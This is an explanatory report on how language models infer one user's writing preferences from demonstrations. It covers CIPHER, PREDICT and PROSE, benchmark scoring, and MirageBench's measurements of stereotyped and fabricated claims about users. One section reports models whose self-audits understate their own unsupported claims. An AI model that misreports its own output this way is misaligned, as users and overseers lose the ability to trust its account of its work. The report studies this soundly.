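# How language models infer one person's preferences from behaviour, and why generic summaries fall short

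## What does it mean to infer one person's preferences from behaviour?

Preference inference means using a record of what a person has done to work out how that person likes things done. A language model (a program that reads and produces text) can read some of a user's past work and write a statement of what the user seems to prefer, which an assistant then follows as an instruction. This is useful because a model otherwise writes in its default style. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) points out that the style a model picks up in training is generic, so its text may feel impersonal to a given user or need extensive editing.

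Suppose a researcher has written five emails commenting on colleagues' draft papers. Each opens with the draft's worst fault, without a greeting, then covers the smaller points in a numbered list and ends with a single emoji. For the sixth draft, she gives an assistant her rough notes and asks it to write the email. She has never told the assistant how she writes, and she may never have put it into words. An assistant using its default style would probably write a polite opening, some praise and a balanced set of suggestions, and she would have to rewrite most of it.

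### The process in outline

The researcher's five emails are trajectories, which are records of what someone did in a task, whether a sequence of moves, choices or edits or the text they wrote. They are also demonstrations, because she did the task in her own way and a system can use the result as evidence of her preferences. A language model reads these demonstrations and writes a preference description, which is a statement in ordinary language of what this one user prefers ("open with the most serious fault, leave out the greeting, number the remaining points, end with one emoji"). The assistant then receives this description along with the notes for the sixth email and writes accordingly. Finally, the assistant's email is compared with the one the researcher would have written.

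Let *p* be the user's true preferences and *w* her demonstrations. The system has access only to *w*, from which it forms an estimate *p̂*, the preference description that the assistant's next text depends on. But *w* depends on more than *p*. If an email bluntly attacks a statistical test, the attack is there because the draft contained a bad test, while the bluntness comes from the writer. The model has to separate the effects of the occasion from those of the person, and five emails give it little evidence for doing so.

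PROSE, a method from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, is one example of how this works in practice. For each new task, PROSE retrieves up to three relevant earlier demonstrations, along with the preferences it inferred from them, and merges those preferences into one description. The assistant writes using this description, or without one if there are no earlier demonstrations. Once the user's own version is available, the system compares the two texts. If they match exactly, learning ends for that task. Otherwise, the model revises its description, and it can repeat this step several times, as a later section explains.

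In the experiments with PROSE, the user and the system each do every task independently, so the system's attempt can always be compared with the user's own text. In everyday use, someone who asks an assistant to write an email doesn't write her own version. The system can then compare its attempt only with her old work or with the changes she makes to the draft before sending it.

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes personalisation as the process that lets the same task specification produce different outcomes for different users. This gives a useful test for any preference description. If the description would lead to much the same email no matter who asked for it, it has not personalised anything, even if it is true of the person.

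### Kinds of evidence

Finished work, such as the five emails, shows what the user does without a suggestion to start from. Much of the earlier research used edits instead. In PRELUDE, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks and scores for comparing methods) that Gao and colleagues published in 2024, the assistant drafts a summary or an email, the user edits the draft if it is unsatisfactory, and the system learns from the changes. Edits show directly what was wrong with a draft, but Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues raise two objections to them. First, users don't edit a draft that is good enough, so a text that meets 65% of a user's preferences can look the same as one that meets all of them. Second, drafts influence the people who edit them, so the final text may reflect the assistant's draft more than the user's taste.

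A choice between options is less informative. A user who picks one of two drafts shows which she prefers but not why. Developers collect many such rankings to train models on what people in general favour, a technique known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Comparisons can also help infer a single user's preferences. In work on four-legged robots by Peng and colleagues (2024), a language model compares pairs of trajectories and infers what the user wants from the differences between them.

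The evidence can also be actions other than writing. *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of PROSE, tested its method on writing and on a small grid world called PICK UP. There, a simulated user walks across a five-by-five grid that holds seven objects of various shapes and colours. Each user likes one shape and one colour, dislikes one of each, and is neutral about the rest. The user collects the objects with liked attributes, avoids those with disliked ones and walks to a goal. A program turns the walk into a structured description in words, from which the language model has to infer the likes and dislikes.

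Even in this small world, the researchers deliberately made the record ambiguous. The user also picks up neutral objects that lie on the shortest path, and the description in words does not reveal which objects those were. A blue circle in the user's collection may therefore mean that she likes blue, that she likes circles, or that it was on her path. More broadly, PREDICT notes that the method requires someone to describe the whole trajectory in words, which may be impossible when the preference lies in subtle patterns of movement.

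A commercial assistant's largest source of evidence is conversation. Xu and colleagues divide a user's data into history, which exists before the task starts (earlier chats, past feedback, demographic details), and interaction data, which arises during the task (corrections, ratings, behavioural patterns, the timing of responses). Some assistants also use email and photographs. The further the evidence is from the task, the more easily the assistant can misread it. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), an account of such a feature at Google, gives the example of a user who buys heavy metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother. The model may take the receipt as a sign of the user's own taste and start suggesting nearby concerts.

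### Stated and implicit preferences

If the researcher types "never open with a greeting", she has stated a preference, and the assistant only has to follow it. If she leaves the greeting out of five emails in a row, the preference is implicit, and a person or a model has to infer it. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction, calling stated preferences "explicit", and add that these are often highly informative but sparse. People seldom write down how they like their emails, and they can't write down habits they don't know they have.

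Developers sometimes use the word "implicit" in a different sense. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, gives "I live near San Francisco" as an example of an implicit preference, because it implies that suggestions should be local. The user has stated a fact from which the model can easily infer what she would want. Inferring a taste for blunt openings from five emails is much harder, since no sentence in them mentions openings. The rest of this report is mostly about this harder kind of inference.

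Xu and colleagues also sort preferences by subject. Behavioural preferences concern how a person communicates and reasons, such as their tone or style of argument, and are often stable across tasks. Topical preferences concern what a person cares about, such as their interests or opinions on particular things, and vary more with context. The researcher's numbered lists are a behavioural preference. Even behavioural preferences can depend on the occasion. PRELUDE's simulated users want different styles for different kinds of summary and email, and the woman who sends her colleagues blunt reviews may well include a greeting when she writes to her mother. A description that leaves out the occasion can therefore fit the five emails but be wrong about what the user prefers in other situations.

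### Why a description in ordinary language?

A system could store what it has learned about a user in many forms. The main reason to store it in words is that the user can then control it. The researcher can read "end with one emoji", see that it is wrong for emails to her head of department, and change it without any technical knowledge.

A written description also works with any model that follows instructions, so the user can in principle take it from one assistant to another, and a developer can replace the underlying model without starting again. PREDICT uses written descriptions for a related reason. People usually give directions in ordinary language, and an assistant can handle inferred preferences alongside those directions if both take the same form. For example, "number the points", which the model inferred, can go in the same list as "keep it under 200 words", which the user typed.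 Descriptions also make prompts shorter. In the PROSE experiments, prompts with a description used roughly a tenth as many tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) as prompts with the user's old texts.

The main alternatives are the following:

- In-context learning puts the user's past examples in the prompt and lets the model imitate them, with no written description.
- A user embedding is a list of numbers, computed from the user's data, which steers the model's output.
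- A per-user reward model scores possible outputs by how much this user would like them, and the system then favours the high scorers.
- Fine-tuning changes the internal parameters of the model itself by further training on the user's texts.

In-context learning is the strongest alternative because it works with a handful of examples. Training on rankings or on a user's texts usually takes far more data than five emails, and it produces nothing the user can read or correct.

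Assistants in use in 2026 mostly store what they learn about a user as text. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT runs a background process that builds its memory from many past conversations, and it offers the user a summary to review and correct. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude saves topics while the user chats and keeps them as short files that the user can read, edit or delete. What it remembers includes communication preferences and working style, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the content that Gemini generates, and eligible users can review and change a memory summary.

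Being able to read a summary is less useful if the assistant also relies on other information. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary is a high-level view and may omit details that ChatGPT can draw on, so a user who corrects it may not have corrected everything that shapes the answers. In the research systems, the description is normally all the assistant receives about the user, which makes the effect of a correction much easier to trace.

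### How researchers set up a test

Checking an inferred preference requires knowing the true one, and real people cannot list all their preferences. Most of the experiments in this report therefore use a synthetic user, a language model instructed to behave as a person with a given set of preferences. In PLUME, the benchmark built for PROSE, GPT-4o plays four users who write emails and five who summarise articles. Each user provides five demonstrations, as in the researcher's case. Synthetic users provide a known answer at low cost, but a model working through a list of preferences probably shows them more regularly than a person would, which makes the inference easier.

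Another language model, called an LLM (large language model) judge, usually then scores the results. PLUME's main score for the assistant's writing is the per preference-component match, or PPCM. A preference component is one separable part of a description, such as "use emojis". For each component of the true preferences, the judge rates the text from -2 (clearly contradicts it) to +2 (clearly exhibits it). The PPCM is the mean of these ratings. If the sixth email has a suitably blunt opening (+2) and a loosely numbered list (+1) but no emoji (-2), its PPCM is 1/3. A separate judge rates how similar the inferred description is to the true one, because a system can write a fitting email from a poor description, or a poorly fitting email from a good description.

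A PPCM of 1/3 means little by itself. Experimenters therefore add two reference points. At the bottom is a system that does the task with no information about the user. At the top is an "oracle", which receives the user's true preferences and so has nothing to infer. Averaged over both writing tasks and four language models, the system without information scored -1.00 in the PROSE experiments and the oracle 1.83. The researchers convert other results to a scale on which these two values are 0% and 100%:

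scaled score = (PPCM − PPCM without information) / (PPCM of the oracle − PPCM without information)

A method with a PPCM of 0.4 would thus be about halfway. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that PROSE improves on an earlier method by 33%, they mean 33 points on this scale, not a score one third higher.

The gap between the two reference points is partly a result of PLUME's design. PLUME deliberately uses preferences that a model does not follow by default, so the system without information scores well below zero. For a user whose taste is close to the default style, the two points would be much closer together, and even a perfect description would improve the assistant's writing only a little.

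## Why do language models describe users in generic or invented terms?

The simplest way to get a description of a user's preferences is to show a language model one example of what the user did and ask it, once, what the user likes. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, CIPHER, which later researchers have used as a baseline. CIPHER ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, but most of the reasons for generic descriptions are easy to see in its procedure.

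### How CIPHER works

CIPHER learns from the user's edits to the assistant's drafts, as in the PRELUDE benchmark. For each new task it goes through these steps:

1. CIPHER converts the text of the task into a list of numbers and finds the earlier tasks with the most similar lists. Gao and colleagues tried retrieving one earlier task and retrieving five.
2. If there are several, the language model merges the descriptions stored with them into one short phrase.
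3. The assistant writes a draft, with this phrase as an instruction.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If she has changed more than a set amount, the language model compares the draft with her version and writes a new description that explains the changes. CIPHER stores it with the task. If she has changed little, CIPHER stores the phrase it has just used, because a model that had to explain a near-absence of edits would conclude that she has no preferences.

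Gao and colleagues measured the user's effort as the smallest number of tokens she would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into her version. Over 200 tasks with a simulated user, the best version of CIPHER reduced this effort by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an assistant that learned nothing. An assistant that received the true preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Three people also edited a mixed set of 20 summaries to fit a given preference. On average, they changed 211 tokens in CIPHER's summaries and 98 in those based on the true preferences.

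CIPHER's descriptions help to explain the shortfall. The simulated user wanted film reviews summarised as questions and answers. At task 12, CIPHER's description for a film review was "The user prefers a straightforward, clear, and concise writing style with factual formatting." By task 123 it had identified the question-and-answer format. For Reddit posts, the user wanted a story told in the second person, and CIPHER's description at task 14 was "Concise and coherent storytelling". It did better elsewhere, and identified early on that the user liked bullet points for encyclopedia articles. But ten of the 15 descriptions that Gao and colleagues print as a random sample contain the word "concise". The user did want brevity in several of these cases, but the word does little to distinguish one kind of summary from another.

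### Where the generic phrases come from

The wording of the request is part of the cause. Gao and colleagues instructed the model to name the user's "generic preference" in a short phrase and to "only recommend those preferences that are widely used". They presumably wanted to exclude quirks of a single document, but a model that follows this instruction will also leave out whatever is peculiar to the user.

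Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured how much the prompts' wording matters. They kept the single, unchecked inference but replaced CIPHER's prompts with their own, in which they told the model to be precise, to consider distinct quirks as well as broad tendencies, and not to soften preferences it had already found. The average PPCM on PLUME rose from 0.14 to 0.74, or from 40% to 61% as a scaled score. About 21 of the 33 points by which PROSE beats CIPHER therefore come from better prompts, and the other 12 from PROSE's refinement and checking.

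Length probably accounts for some of this gain. With GPT-4o, CIPHER's descriptions of the email users averaged 68 characters, and the new prompts raised this to 342. The true preferences had four components for each user and took up about 119 characters, so a short phrase could hardly hold them all. Yet the judge did not rate the longer descriptions as any closer to the true preferences. Their similarity averaged 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 1.44 for CIPHER's. The longer descriptions may have contained more of what the assistant needed, but also more irrelevant detail.

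One example usually fits many explanations, and better wording doesn't change that. Suppose the researcher with the five blunt emails deletes "I hope this finds you well" from an assistant's draft. She may like short emails, dislike pleasantries, leave out greetings only in reviews, or have been in a hurry that day. General explanations are also safer as a matter of logic. Everyone who opens a review with the worst fault they found is direct, but many direct people don't open their reviews that way. "She is direct" is therefore at least as probable as the narrower statement, whatever the evidence, so a model that avoids mistakes will tend to choose it.

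The model also has expectations about people from its training text, and these favour common habits. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of an explanation after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the explanation is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model considers two explanations for the deleted line. Beforehand, it gives a 60% chance to a general taste for concise writing and a 5% chance to a fixed habit of leaving out greetings. Someone with the general taste would delete the line half the time, and someone with the habit would always delete it. The products are 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the general taste is six times as probable, even though the habit makes the deletion more likely. If she deletes the line from five drafts in a row, the products become 0.60 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.019 and 0.05,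 and the habit is nearly three times as probable as the general taste.

CIPHER cannot benefit from this reversal, because it explains each edit separately and merges the explanations later. If it explains each of five edits with the word "concise", the merged explanation is also "concise". Gao and colleagues also tried showing the model all the past edits at once, but this failed for a different reason. Their simulated user had different preferences for different kinds of document, and the model had to write one description for all of them. For summaries, the user had to make 20% more changes than with an assistant that had learned nothing.

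Nobody has shown how much the model's expectations affect the results of these experiments. In their work on PREDICT, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that language models can infer preferences because they have strong priors about human behaviour. They attribute the generic results to a lack of reflection and refinement, and did not test whether the priors were a cause.

The evidence about merging is better. Gao and colleagues examined CIPHER's failures on summaries and found that the merged description tended to be more general than the descriptions that went into it. If some mentioned a "second-person narrative" and others only a "narrative", the model often dropped the second person. Failures were more common at the earlier step, when the model explained a single edit. It often missed the second person there too, and it sometimes reduced a question-and-answer style to "consistent format".

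For emails, CIPHER mostly merged descriptions from the wrong cases. Only about 26% of the earlier tasks it retrieved involved the same kind of email as the new task, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four kinds. A description that covers both letters to friends and reports to superiors can contain only what they have in common. CIPHER still reduced the editing of emails by 73%, which suggests that a fairly general description was enough for the email users in PRELUDE. Some of their preferences, such as "clear", are ones a model follows without being told.

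CIPHER also stores a description without testing it. It could have the assistant redo the task with the new description and check whether the result is closer to the user's version. With "straightforward, clear, and concise", the new draft would probably look much like the old one, which would show that the description was weak. The user's edits to the next draft do provide a later test, but the model that explains them is given only that draft and her version of it. Without the description used to write the draft, it cannot determine whether the description was wrong or the assistant followed it badly. A correct preference may also be lost. If the earlier description led the assistant to number the points, the user has no reason to add numbers, so an explanation of her edits may not mention them.

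Some generic statements stay in a description because they do no visible harm. An assistant told to "be concise and direct" writes much as it would without the instruction. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found this phrase among the preferences that PROSE had inferred and then discarded. Discarding such phrases hardly changed the scores, and they attribute this to the phrases often matching the model's default behaviour. Someone who looks only at the quality of the assistant's writing will therefore not notice how much of a description is padding.

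### Putting a number on "generic"

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a statement narrows down who the user is. If a share *s* of users fits a statement, then learning that it is true of this user provides

information in bits = −log₂ *s*

Each bit halves the number of people she could be. In the following illustration, the shares are invented:

| Statement about the researcher | Share of users it fits | Information |
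|---|---|---|
| Prefers clear writing | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| Prefers short emails | 50% | 1 bit |
| Numbers her points | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| Opens with the worst fault and no greeting | 1% | 6.6 bits |

The last statement carries about 90 times as much information as the first. Combining several generic statements adds very little. Four independent statements that each fit 95% of users together fit 81% of them and provide 0.3 bits. If each fit only 10% of users, the four together would pick out one person in 10,000.

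The share depends on which group we count. Numbered points may be unusual in emails generally but quite common among academics who review papers. A detail can also be informative without being useful. Knowing that the researcher keeps a parrot would narrow down who she is considerably, but it wouldn't help a model write her emails. Conversely, a preference that almost everyone shares can be worth stating if the model violates it by default. If models wrote long-winded emails and nearly everyone disliked them, an instruction to be brief would help nearly everyone. But a developer could give that instruction once for all users, without inferring anything about any of them.

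### What a generic summary costs the user

Suppose a system accurately sums up the researcher's five emails as "prefers direct, concise and well-structured writing". The assistant uses this summary to write a short email with a greeting, a sentence of praise and some tidy paragraphs. The researcher has to delete the opening, move the faulty statistical test to the top, number the other points and add her emoji, which is nearly as much work as if the assistant had known nothing about her. Reading the summary doesn't help her either, because it contains nothing false for her to correct.

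The email users in PLUME show roughly how much is lost. One of them writes sharply critical reviews of papers, with short, punchy sentences, asides in brackets and assertive expressions. "Direct and concise" would cover perhaps half of that. With CIPHER's descriptions, the assistant's emails had an average PPCM of 0.33 across all the email users and four language models, compared with -0.91 without any information and 1.95 with the true preferences. CIPHER thus closed about 43% of the gap between having no information and having the true preferences. The version that merges five descriptions scored 0.25, within the margin of error of the version that uses one.

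These figures probably overstate what an ordinary user would lose, since PLUME leaves out preferences that a model follows by default. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also had to adapt CIPHER to learn from finished texts, because Gao and colleagues had designed it to learn from edits.

### Descriptions that are specific but invented

A system can avoid generic statements by making claims about a user that go beyond its evidence, which is called over-inference. The formula above assumes that a statement is true, so a false statement that fits 1% of people looks just as informative as a true one, but it will mislead the assistant. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) measured how often over-inference happens, using a benchmark called MirageBench.

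MirageBench contains 150 personas, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as occupation, hobbies, diet and living situation. The assistant sees only three remarks by the user, which typically reveal an occupation and one or two hobbies. One persona, for example, mentions a job as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, a weekend of rock climbing, and a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The assistant then has six tasks: write a dating profile for the user, plan their weekend in an unfamiliar city, write them a letter of recommendation, choose them a $100 birthday gift, describe their home, and say what stresses them most.

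Twelve models from seven families did these tasks for every persona, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted as judge. It extracted 143,616 claims about users from the responses and put each into one of four classes:

- A grounded claim restates what the user said, such as that the software engineer enjoys climbing.
- A reasonable claim goes one common-sense step further. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions watching anime until 4 a.m. and may therefore be a night owl.
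- A stereotype replaces evidence about the individual with what is typical of a group, as when a model gives the software engineer a modern, functional apartment.
- A fabricated claim has no basis at all, for instance that the climber with the cat is looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims that are stereotypes or fabricated. It was between 35% and 49% for every model and averaged 41.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the highest. On average, 25.9% of a model's claims were grounded, 32.5% reasonable, 10.5% stereotypes and 31.1% fabricated. GPT-5.4-nano made the fewest claims, but 37.6% of them were still over-inferences.

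The rates varied much more between tasks than between models:

| Task | Over-inferred | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
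| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

Sun and colleagues' abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, slightly above the 57.8% in their detailed results. A climber's three remarks give a model enough to choose a sensible gift, such as a bag for climbing chalk. They don't mention the climber's home, so for the task about the home the model relies on the climber's occupation, which is why stereotypes are most common there. Letters of recommendation contain few stereotypes but the most fabrication. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the genre, because a convincing letter has to mention achievements and the remarks contain none.

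Stereotypes resemble the generic descriptions that CIPHER produces, because both fill a gap with what is common, whether among people in general or among software engineers. A stereotype sounds more personal, but it may add little. If most software engineers did live in modern apartments, "lives in a modern apartment" would provide hardly any new information about a user whose job the assistant already knew.

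To study stereotypes more closely, Sun and colleagues divided the personas into three equal groups. Some fit common associations with their job or background, some are neutral, and some defy those associations, like a kindergarten teacher who knits scarves and deadlifts 500 pounds. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the first group, 43.9% for the neutral group and 37.0% for the last. All twelve models had their lowest rate on the last group. The rate counts unsupported claims whether or not they are false, so this result doesn't show that models understand unusual people better. A more likely explanation is that a knitting weightlifter doesn't suggest a ready-made type. Stereotypes account for about two thirds of the difference between the first and last groups, and fabrication accounts for the rest.

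Invented claims can also accumulate in an assistant's memory. In a pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had each model update a written profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended with more than 120 inferred attributes, and the five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of entries per round. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" in the profile even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The models had instructions to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so growth was to be expected. It is more worrying that they failed to correct entries, but two personas are too few to show how common this is.

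### Can a model catch its own inventions?

If models could identify their own unsupported claims, a system could have them remove those claims before storing anything. Sun and colleagues therefore prompted each model, after every response, to list the claims it had made about the user and sort them into the same four classes. They then compared this self-audit with the judge's classifications.

Within a single model, the self-audit was moderately informative. Sun and colleagues split each model's responses at that model's median level of over-inference, as scored by the judge. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model's own audit gives a higher rate to a response above the median than to one below it. Guessing would give 0.5. The values ranged from 0.58 for Qwen3-8B to 0.83 for Qwen3.6-plus, and eight of the twelve models reached at least 0.75.

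Sun and colleagues describe this as a model's ability to rank its own claims, but they compared whole responses. They could not match individual claims because the model and the judge each extracted their own lists, and GPT-5.5's lists were nearly three times as long as the judge's. Differences between tasks may also explain some of the agreement. A model that rated all its descriptions of homes as worse than all its gift suggestions would beat chance without recognising any invented claims.

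The self-audit was misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as over-inferences, the lowest rate of the twelve models, while the judge gave it the highest rate, 48.7%. Kimi-K2.5 had a self-audit rate of 58.2% and a judge rate of 43.1%. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the two rates was -0.60, so models with lower self-audit rates tended to have higher judge rates. Sun and colleagues suggest that models differ in how strictly they label claims. A model that labels nearly all its claims as reasonable may apply an equally loose standard when writing them.

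This correlation is very uncertain because it comes from only twelve models, some of them closely related. The 95% confidence interval runs from -0.90 to +0.06, and Sun and colleagues call the finding exploratory. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the two models that reported the least over-inference. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of about -0.33. The evidence that models reporting less over-inference actually do worse is therefore weak, but there is no sign that they do better. A developer can use a model's self-audit to decide which of its responses to recheck, but should not choose a model because it reports few inventions.

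### Is over-inference always an error?

Some of MirageBench's tasks can't be answered well without inventing details. Sun and colleagues told the models to be "specific and personalized", and in one task the user asks what the assistant thinks their home looks like. That user wants a guess, and a model that declined would score perfectly but be of no use. Yet the judge counts every unsupported detail against the model, even the claim in the itinerary task that the user is planning a weekend trip. Sun and colleagues argue that an assistant has no special access to a user's intentions, but they accept that this way of counting makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound. Their argument is weak for the itinerary task, because a request for a weekend itinerary is evidence that the user may be planning a weekend away.

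A true claim can also count as over-inference. The judge classifies each claim by the three remarks alone and uses the user's full profile only to flag contradictions. The claim that the software engineer lives in a modern apartment therefore counts as a stereotype even if it is true. This rule is easier to defend, because the assistant could not have known the claim was right and would have made it about another software engineer too. But it means that 41.6% is the rate of unsupported claims, and the rate of false claims could be much lower.

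The classification seems fairly reliable. One person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers, and agreed with the judge on the exact class in 90% of cases and on whether the claim was an over-inference in 95%. However, this check involved only one annotator and one judge. The judge is also a newer version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate of the twelve. Sun and colleagues have left a check with a second judge to future work.

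In another part of the experiment, Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could reasonably infer from the three remarks and to explain each inference. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these claims incorrect. This result is the most relevant to preference descriptions, because writing one is more like making such a list than writing a letter of recommendation. If a system asks for evidence with each preference, the model will probably invent far less than the main results suggest.

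However, the class of reasonable claims allows the riskiest step in inferring preferences, which is generalising from a single example. If one late night makes a user a possible night owl, one email without a greeting could mean that the researcher never uses greetings. Before PROSE checked its results, it inferred from a single text that the user wanted to "include metric prefixes explicitly", which was a feature of that text and not a preference.

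A useful description therefore has to be both specific and supported, which is difficult because a more specific claim needs more evidence. All five of the researcher's emails support "prefers clear writing", but that description wouldn't change what the assistant does. "Has no patience with junior colleagues" would set her apart, but the emails show only that she is blunt, not why. "Opens a review with its most serious fault" meets both requirements, because few people do this and she did it in all five emails. To find descriptions like this, a system needs a way to detect that "prefers clear writing" isn't enough to reproduce her emails, and CIPHER never checks this.

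## How does repeated comparison with the user's own work sharpen a description?

A system can find what a description lacks by having the assistant use it on a task the user has already done and comparing the two results. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built PREDICT around this test in October 2024 and developed it into PROSE, which they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Both methods use iterative refinement, in which a language model rewrites the description and the assistant retries the task until its attempt matches the user's demonstration or the system reaches a step limit. The attempts, called candidate trajectories, are used only for this comparison.

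### The loop step by step

For each new task, PROSE does the following:

1. It retrieves up to three relevant earlier demonstrations (PREDICT retrieved up to five) and the preferences it inferred from them. A language model merges these preferences into one description, with instructions to remove repetition but keep the original level of detail.
2. The assistant does the task under this description, or in its default style if this is the user's first task.
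3. The system compares the attempt with the user's own version. If they match exactly, learning ends for this task.
4. Otherwise, the language model receives the task, the current description, the attempt and the user's version. It rewrites the description to account for the differences.
5. The assistant does the same task again under the new description.
6. The system repeats steps 3 to 5 until the attempt matches, the model leaves the description unchanged, or it reaches the limit. PREDICT allowed three rewrites for each demonstration and PROSE allows five.
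7. The system splits the descriptions into components, drops those that the user's other demonstrations don't support, and stores the rest. The next two sections cover this step.

The scores in the experiments come from step 2, before the system has learned anything from the user's version of the task. A description that fits an old demonstration therefore raises the score only if it also helps with a new one.

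Step 4 corrects a weakness of CIPHER, whose model explained the user's edits without seeing the description behind the draft. PROSE gives the model that description, so it can work out which instruction failed or is missing. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also instruct it to make the fewest possible changes, and to change nothing unless it finds a clear difference. A model that rewrote everything in each round could easily lose a preference it had already found. *PrefPO* (2026), a general method for improving prompts, has a variant with a similar restriction.

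The system can match the user exactly in the PICK UP grid, where it only has to collect the same objects. An exact match is very unlikely in writing, because two people almost never write the same email word for word, so the loop presumably runs until the model stops changing the description or reaches the limit.

### One email through two rounds

Suppose the system has only the researcher's notes on a colleague's draft and the email she wrote from them. Given the notes but no description of her preferences, the assistant writes an email that thanks the colleague for an interesting draft, praises the introduction, and suggests in the third paragraph that he "might reconsider" a statistical test. Her email opens with "The test in section 3 is wrong for paired data", lists four smaller points by number, and ends with an emoji.

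In the first round, the model compares the two texts and picks out mainly the thanks and the praise. It writes, "Be direct and critical. Leave out greetings and compliments." The assistant's next email has no greeting or praise, but it lists all the faults in one paragraph, starting with a missing label on a graph and getting to the statistical test near the end.

In the second round, the model compares this new email with hers. Both emails now lack a greeting and praise, so the remaining differences are the order of the faults, the numbering and the emoji. The model changes the description to "Open with the most serious fault, without a greeting. Number the remaining points. End with one emoji." This description is much more useful than the first, although the model has seen only one of her emails.

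### Why a fresh attempt helps

Let *w* be the user's demonstration, *p̂*ₛ the description after *s* rewrites, and *a*ₛ the assistant's attempt under that description. Each rewrite then has the form

*p̂*ₛ₊₁ = rewrite(*p̂*ₛ, *a*ₛ, *w*)

A system could save computation by keeping the first attempt, *a*₀, and using it for every comparison. In the example, the second comparison would then include the thanks and the praise again, although the model had already dealt with them. The model would have to predict which differences the new description removes, whereas a fresh attempt shows which ones remain. The model might well have predicted that "direct" would make the assistant open with the worst fault, but the second email shows that it doesn't.

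A new attempt can also reveal that an instruction is too strong. If the model writes "be harsh" and the assistant insults the colleague, comparing that draft with the researcher's own work shows that the researcher is blunt but not rude. The first draft was too polite to reveal this.

Even a single comparison between two versions of the same task also helps separate the person's habits from the details of the occasion. Both emails mention the faulty statistical test because both come from the same notes, so it is not a difference that the model has to account for.

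A language model's wording varies from one attempt to the next, even under the same description, so some of the differences between an attempt and the user's own work are accidents. A model told to explain the differences may mistake these accidents for the user's preferences.

### What happens to real descriptions

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues print some descriptions from successive rounds. One simulated user wanted second-person narrative, onomatopoeia, imagery and the style of an old-time radio broadcast. The description developed like this:

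| Round | Main content or change |
|---|---|
| 1 | Vivid imagery and metaphor, a narrative style, direct address to the reader, an "immersive experience" |
| 2 | Adds a conversational and "auditory" tone and a sense of nostalgia |
| 3 | Drops the nostalgia, adds "auditory imagery and live storytelling" |
| 4 | Makes the style "reminiscent of a radio broadcast" |
| 5 | Makes it a "classic" broadcast with a "nostalgic and whimsical tone" |

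The first description would suit many kinds of storytelling, while the last one names the format. The radio broadcast appears only in the fourth round, so a limit of three rounds, as in PREDICT, would have stopped the loop before it appeared. Even the fifth description doesn't mention onomatopoeia, though "auditory imagery" may lead the assistant to use some.

In other examples, the inferred preference drifts from round to round. For a user who wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, the model first wrote that the assistant should include symbols or emojis. It limited them in the third round, restored emojis for emphasis in the fourth, and reduced their number in the fifth. Each change may have been a sensible reaction to the latest attempt, but together they look more like overcorrections in both directions than progress towards a settled preference.

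For a user who wanted a podcast style, the model identified the format in the second round. By the fifth, it had also added a preference for titles "evoking transformation and mystery" and an ending with "harmony and enlightenment". The user had neither preference, and the model probably took both from the one summary it was comparing. Repeated comparison makes a description more specific even when the added detail comes only from the text, so PREDICT and PROSE check the description against other demonstrations.

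### The gridworld experiment

PICK UP, the small grid world described earlier, isolates inference better than writing does because a pathfinding program, instead of a language model, turns the inferred likes and dislikes into a route. Any error in what the system collects therefore comes almost entirely from the inferred preferences.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used ten simulated users, each with five demonstrations, and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds. For each object it collected, the system gained a point for a liked attribute and lost one for a disliked attribute, and the total was called the return. They also measured the overlap between the inferred and true preferences, which is the number of preferences in both sets divided by the number in either.

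The paper's example shows why a match is weaker evidence than it seems. The grid contains a red pentagon, a red square, a yellow triangle, a blue circle and a green pentagon, and the user collects the last three. She likes yellow and circles and dislikes red and squares, so she earns one point each for the triangle and the circle. She earns nothing for the green pentagon, which she collected only because it was on her way.

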